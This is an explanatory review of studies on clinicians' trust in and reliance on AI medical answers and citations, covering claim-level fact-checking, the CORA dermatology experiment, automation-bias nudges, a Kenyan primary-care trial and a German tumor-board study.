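No published study appears to have measured how often clinicians open the references in an AI answer, though OpenEvidence could presumably find out from its logs. The nearest figures come from other settings, including a library that tracked clicks on links in literature searches prepared by its staff, as described in *When patrons "click" with the library's literature searches*. Patrons clicked 10% of the 10,381 links to scholarly articles, compared with 38% of the links to UpToDate's quick-reference articles. People who request a literature search presumably want to read articles, so clinicians who want a quick answer may open even fewer. At 10%,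 a clinician would open about three of the 33 references in an average OpenEvidence answer.

How often clinicians open sources also depends on the case. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, physicians summarizing complex patient records opened an average of 2.9 links to clinical notes per review, with averages of 5.8 for one patient and 0.9 for another. Clinicians may therefore check more sources when something seems unclear. Mrs. N.'s oncologist would have little reason to check further if the answer fluently recommended the usual dose and cited the current guideline.

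### Checking an answer claim by claim

Some developers try to make checking easier by linking each claim to its own evidence. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes one method:

1. A model writes an answer using guideline passages.
2. It splits the answer into "atomic facts", the smallest claims that a reader can check separately. The median was seven per answer.
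3. For each claim, the system retrieves seven new passages, and the model marks the claim true or false.
4. The model rewrites the false claims and checks them again, up to three times.
5. It puts the corrected claims back into the answer and links each one to the most relevant passages.

Several of the same researchers then tested how this kind of checking affects trust. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings to AI recommendations for cancer treatment. The trial compared fact-checking with a baseline and several traditional ways of explaining an AI recommendation. The share of clinicians who expressed trust was 26.9% at baseline and 66.5% with fact-checking.

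Adams and colleagues also report the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. Claim-by-claim fact-checking had a d of 0.94. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical rating with fact-checking would be higher than about 83% of the baseline ratings. Traditional explanations had a d of 0.25 to 0.50, so fact-checking was more persuasive.

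These figures do not separate trust in right recommendations from trust in wrong ones. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right and the number clinicians trust rises from 27 to 67, all 67 could be right, which would be an excellent result. But clinicians could also trust right and wrong recommendations equally often, in which case the number of wrong ones they accept would rise from about five to about 13.

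Some of the added trust may be deserved, because the method also corrects answers. On questions about 40 real tumor board patients, an evaluator judged that fact-checking had improved half the answers and made 7.5% worse. But it caught only 46% of the false claims in those answers, compared with 78% on the questions the developers had used to refine it. A clinician would see each missed claim marked as true and linked to a guideline passage, which could make it more convincing than the same claim with no label.

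Another randomized comparison, *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), tested UroBot, a retrieval chatbot that shows a preview of the source text beside each reference. Thirty urologists compared it with ChatGPT on 10 cancer cases. They rated UroBot higher for correct recommendations (73% against 50%) and for sources they could verify (84% against 35%), and they trusted it more. They may have trusted it more because it showed its sources or because its advice was better. In either case, the results don't show how they would have reacted to a wrong answer with a convincing preview.

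### Appropriate reliance

Suppose Mrs. N.'s oncologist has already decided on a dose and then receives the system's answer. There are four possible outcomes:

| System's answer | Oncologist accepts it | Oncologist rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right: 100 milligrams | She receives the right dose | Good advice goes to waste |
| Wrong: 200 milligrams | She receives twice the right dose | The oncologist catches the error |

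Clinicians rely on a model appropriately when they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Automation bias leads them to accept wrong answers, and excessive suspicion leads them to reject right ones. Because trust affects how clinicians respond to both right and wrong answers, a study of reliance has to report results for each separately.

To measure reliance, researchers look at cases in which the clinician and the system disagree at first. Two rates are useful:

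adoption of right advice = wrong answers that the clinician replaces with the system's right answer / all cases where the clinician is wrong and the system is right

resistance to wrong advice = right answers that the clinician keeps / all cases where the clinician is right and the system is wrong

Both would be 100% for an ideal clinician. Someone who always accepted the system's answer would score 100% on adoption and zero on resistance.

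### How citations affected 46 physicians

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* is the most informative experiment so far because it measured both rates and asked physicians about the citations. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from a retrieval system called CORA along with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought that answer was correct, and then kept or changed their own.

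The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse.

The physicians adopted right advice 64.3% of the time and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time, so they did not simply defer to the system. But both rates depended strongly on whether they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

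| First answers | What the physician then did | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when no citation did.

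Relying on the citations was still reasonable, since apparent support was a useful sign that CORA was right. Among the disagreements in the table, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) when a citation seemed to support it, and in 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. But physicians treated apparent support as stronger evidence than it was. Conversely, when no citation seemed supportive, they kept 33 wrong answers that CORA could have corrected.

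Average accuracy can reward too much deference. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so a physician who accepted every answer would have scored higher than the physicians in the study did. But that physician would have given up all 48 right answers that CORA contradicted, whereas the real physicians gave up 17. (They changed 23 answers from right to wrong in total, but CORA had agreed with them on the other six.) A hospital might reasonably prefer the lower average if some of those 48 errors were dangerous.

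The experiment does not prove that citations caused the physicians to accept wrong answers. The researchers did not assign good or bad citations at random, and the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians already inclined to accept an answer may have found its citations more convincing. The most worrying figure also comes from only 23 decisions. A stronger test would show clinicians right and wrong answers, each paired at random with a supporting passage, a passage that only matches the topic, a contradicting passage or no passage. The researchers propose an experiment along these lines.

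Retrieval probably raised the accuracy of CORA's answers too little to explain much of the physicians' improvement. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, whose accuracy on the larger question set rose by only 1.4 percentage points with retrieval. Most of its correct answers evidently came from parametric knowledge. The citations may still have persuaded physicians to accept those answers, but this wasn't tested because no group saw the answers without citations. Physicians may also have improved simply by thinking about each question a second time.

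The physicians had to rate every passage, which busy clinicians do not have to do. The software also highlighted the relevant sentences and withheld the name of each source, so physicians could judge whether a passage matched the answer but not whether it came from an old edition. An outdated source, such as the 2023 edition of guideline G, can fully support a wrong answer, so the researchers go too far when they argue that no source could truly have supported one.

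### Resisting wrong advice

Wrong advice can mislead physicians even without citations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors inserted. Physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the training did not fully protect them.

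A warning about a particular answer may work better than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases, three of them with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating calculated from evaluations by three other models. The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

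This result is promising because the warnings could direct clinicians to the answers that most need checking. However, half the cases contained errors, compared with about one in eight of CORA's answers. When errors are rarer, a larger share of warnings will be false alarms, and clinicians may start to ignore them. Other models may also find inserted errors easier to spot than mistakes they would make themselves. For example, if all of them had learned the old dose of drug A, the light for Mrs. N. could be green.

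Whether clinicians form their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer also seems to matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it first. The physicians in the CORA study always answered before seeing the AI's answer, which may have helped them resist its errors. Clinicians who ask about an unfamiliar specialty often won't have an answer of their own, so they could be less likely to resist such errors.

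A small memory experiment suggests one reason why expecting help might weaken people's ability to check it. Scarampi and colleagues scanned the brains of 36 young adults who saw pictures and were then told to remember them, forget them, or rely on a reminder during a later test. A computer model trained to tell remembering from forgetting classified 76% of the reminder cases as forgetting. People who don't remember the original can't check the reminder against it. Nonalgorithmic sees a parallel with clinical AI but cautions that the study does not show clinicians losing skills. Remembering a picture briefly is also very different from learning to treat cancer.

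### A randomized trial in Kenyan primary care

Experiments with written cases cannot show whether patients benefit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more direct test at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without an AI assistant. Between April and July 2025, these clinicians treated 9,691 patients in the trial.

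The assistant, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o inside the electronic record. It automatically reviewed what the clinical officer had entered and displayed its advice with a green (no concerns), yellow (minor concerns) or red (critical concerns) signal. Its context was the patient's record and a fixed prompt meant to keep the advice in line with Kenyan guidelines. The published description includes no search for guideline passages.

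The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and harmful errors. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the group without it.

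The trial therefore did not show that the assistant reduced treatment failure. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range was from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They found no sign that the assistant caused serious harm, but such events were too rare for them to rule it out.

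Documentation improved with AI Consult. Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high when clinicians had the tool. Clinicians may have reasoned better, or they may have copied the assistant's suggestions into the record, and an expert reading the record cannot always tell which. A clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or the treatment of high blood pressure would have been stronger evidence of better decisions, but the trial found none.

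The experts also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had shown a red alert, and judged its output definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since most of the advice was sound, the more common problem here was probably that clinicians followed too little of it. A tool can therefore give good advice and still have little effect on patients. Adding citations might help if clinicians didn't follow the advice because they doubted it, but Agweyu and colleagues did not test this.

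### A tumor board that decided first

The study closest to Mrs. N.'s situation is small but used real decisions. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, tested two models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, on 17 patients at a tumor board in Mainz, Germany. Both models were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, so the patients' data stayed inside the hospital.

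The models received each patient's diagnosis, cancer stage, scan and pathology reports, and earlier treatment. The prompt instructed them to follow the German guideline first and then European and American ones, but it included no guideline text, so any guideline content had to come from their training. The board made its decision as usual before seeing the models' recommendations, because the ethics committee allowed changes only where a model had identified something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

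The board changed its recommendation for one of the 17 patients (6%, 95% CI 0% to 29%) after Gemma's output included an incidental scan finding that nobody had followed up. This was useful, but the information came from the patient's own file, so a guideline passage would not have been necessary.

The treatment advice was much less reliable. Gemma's first choice matched the board's full first-line treatment for six patients, and gpt-oss's did for seven. Board members marked potentially hazardous information in 27% of their 93 ratings of Gemma's answers and 17% of their 83 ratings of gpt-oss's. Because several members could flag the same answer, these percentages don't show how many answers were flagged. In some cases, a model ignored earlier radiotherapy that was clearly documented in the file. Supplying the guideline might have corrected some errors, but the model might still have overlooked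 the patient's history.

The board's procedure probably limited the harm, because its members decided before they saw the models' advice and could then discuss it together. The study therefore cannot show how they would have acted if they had seen the advice first.

Neither study isolates the effect of added context. The Kenyan trial compared an assistant with no assistant, and the German study did not test the models with guideline text. A suitable trial would randomly assign clinicians to the same model with or without retrieved guidelines, ideally with a third group that had no AI. The difference between the two AI groups would probably be smaller than the difference between AI and no AI, so a trial measuring patient outcomes would have to be very large. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as death and hospitalization would take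 more than 100,000 patients. A smaller trial could measure whether clinicians prescribed the right dose and whether they opened the source before prescribing.
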